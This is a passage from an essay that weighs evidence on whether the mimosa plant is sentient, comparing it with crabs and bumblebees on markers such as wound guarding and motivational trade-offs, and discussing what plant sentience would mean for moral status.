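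Intact animals keep tending the wound, so duration seems to matter. Elwood argues that changes which long outlast a shock cannot be mere reflexes. A touched mimosa also stays shut after the touch, for 5 to 15 minutes according to Cosca (2023), but that is the time its motor cells take to refill. In Elwood's hermit crabs, an earlier shock changed how the animals responded to something new. Shocked crabs investigated a new shell sooner than other crabs did and moved into it more readily, even when researchers offered it a day later.

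Lidocaine stops a mimosa folding, but that shows only that the drug works on the plant. To test whether an injured mimosa seeks the painkiller, researchers could divide each plant's roots between two pots, add a little lidocaine to one pot and repeatedly injure the leaves of some plants. If the injured plants grew more roots into the lidocaine pot than the uninjured ones did, that would suggest that injury makes them seek the drug. The uninjured plants are needed as a control because lidocaine might attract or poison roots for reasons unrelated to wounds.

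**Trading one need against another.** The mimosa gives up light when it folds, and it reopens sooner when it is short of light.

| Marker | Crabs and their relatives | Mimosa |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to avoid harm | Yes | Not shown; apparently no proper test |
| Avoiding a place linked with harm | Yes | The usual test does not suit a rooted plant |
| Guarding a wound | Yes | Folds after a cut, but also after a harmless touch |
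| Seeking painkillers | No test reported by 2021 | No test |
| Trading one need against another | Yes | Seems to meet it |

Most entries in the mimosa's column are missing or unsuitable tests, and hardly any are clear failures. This supports Segundo-Ortin and Calvo's request for more research but not their hypothesis, because an untested marker makes the hypothesis neither more nor less likely.

### Credit to the plant, or a weaker marker?

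*Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, a 2024 study of shore crabs, explains why researchers value the fifth marker. A pure reflex should be the same whether an animal is hungry or well fed. If the response varies with the animal's other needs, some higher-level process must be bringing those needs together.

By this reasoning, the mimosa's leaf-closing is more than a reflex. *State dependence, personality, and plants* found that mimosas low on energy closed their leaflets less often when disturbed, so a plant's condition affects whether it responds, not only how quickly it recovers.

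According to Dung's commentary, when a plant has a supposed indicator of animal sentience, either the plant is sentient or the indicator is poor. Mason and Lavery supply evidence that an indicator can be poor. Rats without the upper brain drink more sugar solution when they have gone without food. Thirsty people drink more after seeing happy faces than after angry ones, even when the faces appear too briefly for them to notice. Responses can evidently vary with need or emotional cues without any awareness of what causes the change.

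Mason and Lavery call such markers "red herrings". They reject as evidence of feeling any response that also occurs in plants, single cells, severed spinal cords, animals without the upper brain or people who are unaware of the stimulus. The mimosa is one of their examples, because lidocaine weakens its response and its habituation seems specific to the stimulus. A defender of plant feeling will object that this assumes plants feel nothing, and Mason and Lavery admit that not everyone shares the assumption. Even without plants on the list, though, the rats and the thirsty people still show that a response can depend on need without being felt.

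Ten Cate explains in the commentary how a plant could meet the marker so easily. Students of animal behaviour learn to separate what a behaviour is for from what causes it. Black-headed gulls remove broken eggshells from the nest after their chicks hatch. Niko Tinbergen and his colleagues found that the white inside of the shell attracts predators, so removing it protects the chicks. The gull need not know this. It responds to features of the shell such as colour and shape, and natural selection has favoured that response. Ten Cate accuses Segundo-Ortin and Calvo of mixing up the two questions when they describe a bean shoot as trying to reach a pole.

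"Trading light against safety" likewise describes what the mimosa's timing achieves. The cause could be much simpler. Suppose the reopening time depends only on the plant's sugar store, s, which runs from 0 (empty) to 1 (full):

reopening time in minutes = 3 + 10 × s

Under the invented formula, a starved plant reopens after 3 minutes and a well-supplied one after 13, roughly the range that Jensen and colleagues measured. Danger does not appear in the formula, and nothing in the modelled plant compares it with hunger, yet anyone watching would say that the hungry plant takes more risks. A phone that dims its screen when the battery runs low works in the same way. Researchers do not know the mechanism in real plants.

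Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, let bumblebees choose between unheated feeders and feeders heated to 55 °C. The bees avoided the hot feeders when the unheated ones held strong sugar solution, and used them more as that solution became weaker. They chose by feeder colours they had learned. The team concludes that the trade-off took place in the brain, because a change in the heat sensors alone could not produce it.

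The marker has an easy version and a harder one. An organism meets the easy version if its response changes with its condition. The mimosa does, but so do systems that feel nothing, so this is very weak evidence of feeling. An organism meets the harder version if it weighs two different things against each other and uses what it has learned about them. Bees do, and nobody has tested whether a mimosa does. Researchers could test this by using a coloured light that predicts damage and checking whether well-lit plants fold at the light while shaded plants stay open. The test would first require a mimosa that can learn what the light means.

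Anyone who discounts the mimosa's quicker reopening as evidence of feeling should, to be consistent, also discount a study that finds only that hungry animals react less to a painful stimulus. The evidence for crabs is stronger, because crabs also remember where they received shocks and change their later choices.

Carranza-Pinedo also asks whether a valenced response, such as approaching or avoiding something, is evidence of a valenced state. Even if the mimosa met the harder version, someone would still have to show that the plant minds the danger it weighs.

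### What is at stake

Markers matter outside the laboratory because many ethicists tie moral status to sentience. According to Terrill and Veit, another commentator, the philosopher Josh Milburn, worries that sentient plants would create dilemmas even for vegans and could make morality overwhelmingly demanding, perhaps to the point of human extinction. Milburn still thinks eating plants is the best choice, and Terrill and Veit agree. Farm animals eat plants too, so giving up vegetables for meat would not generally spare plants.

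Terrill and Veit propose that sentience and moral status both come in degrees. Plants may have "quasi-sentience", feelings so faint that we could hardly imagine them, and this would give them partial moral status. People would then have some reason to avoid harming plants, though the interests of animals would usually outweigh it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this might work. Suppose the chance that a mimosa feels is 1%, and that harming a feeling mimosa matters a thousandth as much as harming a pig. Then each mimosa counts for

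0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 of a pig

and harming 100,000 mimosas would be as bad as harming one pig. If the chance is 0.1% and the harm matters only a hundred-thousandth as much, the number rises to 100 million. Terrill and Veit want the value set low enough for animals to win even against a lot of plants, but they allow that a whole forest might outweigh one pig. Nothing in the evidence tells anyone which numbers to use.

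The argument has two problems. First, a trait that comes in degrees can also be absent. Eyesight ranges from excellent to barely able to tell light from dark, but a stone has none. So if feeling comes in degrees, plants could have a faint form of it, though that is no reason to think they do. Second, Terrill and Veit adopt the wide sense of "sentience" and then treat it as the source of interests that people can harm. If a mimosa had only neutral sensations, it is hard to say what harm a touch would do it.

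Brooks Pribac similarly argues that calling plants sentient is misleading, because most people associate sentience with good or bad feelings and nobody has evidence of such feelings in plants. She adds that it may trivialise the suffering of animals. Terrill and Veit reply to worries of this kind that moral status is not a fixed quantity, so granting some to plants takes none from pigs. That is true in principle, but Brooks Pribac is concerned with how people will hear the word. People who are used to hearing plants called sentient may take the word less seriously when someone applies it to lobsters.

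Terrill and Veit also mention the suggestion, which they call speculation, that plants capable of fast, surprising movements might have more feeling than others. If so, the mimosa would have more feeling than most plants. People already tend to see minds in things that move at human speed, so this criterion especially needs independent evidence.

Uncertainty has often been enough to justify protecting animals, because pain is a serious possibility and farms and laboratories affect huge numbers of them. Pecere observes that these ethical arguments now encourage scientists to take analogies with plants more seriously, though few people connect plant sentience with the regulation of industry. Caution can be a good reason to protect an organism before the evidence is in, but the risk of wrongly ignoring a mimosa's pain is not evidence that the mimosa feels pain.
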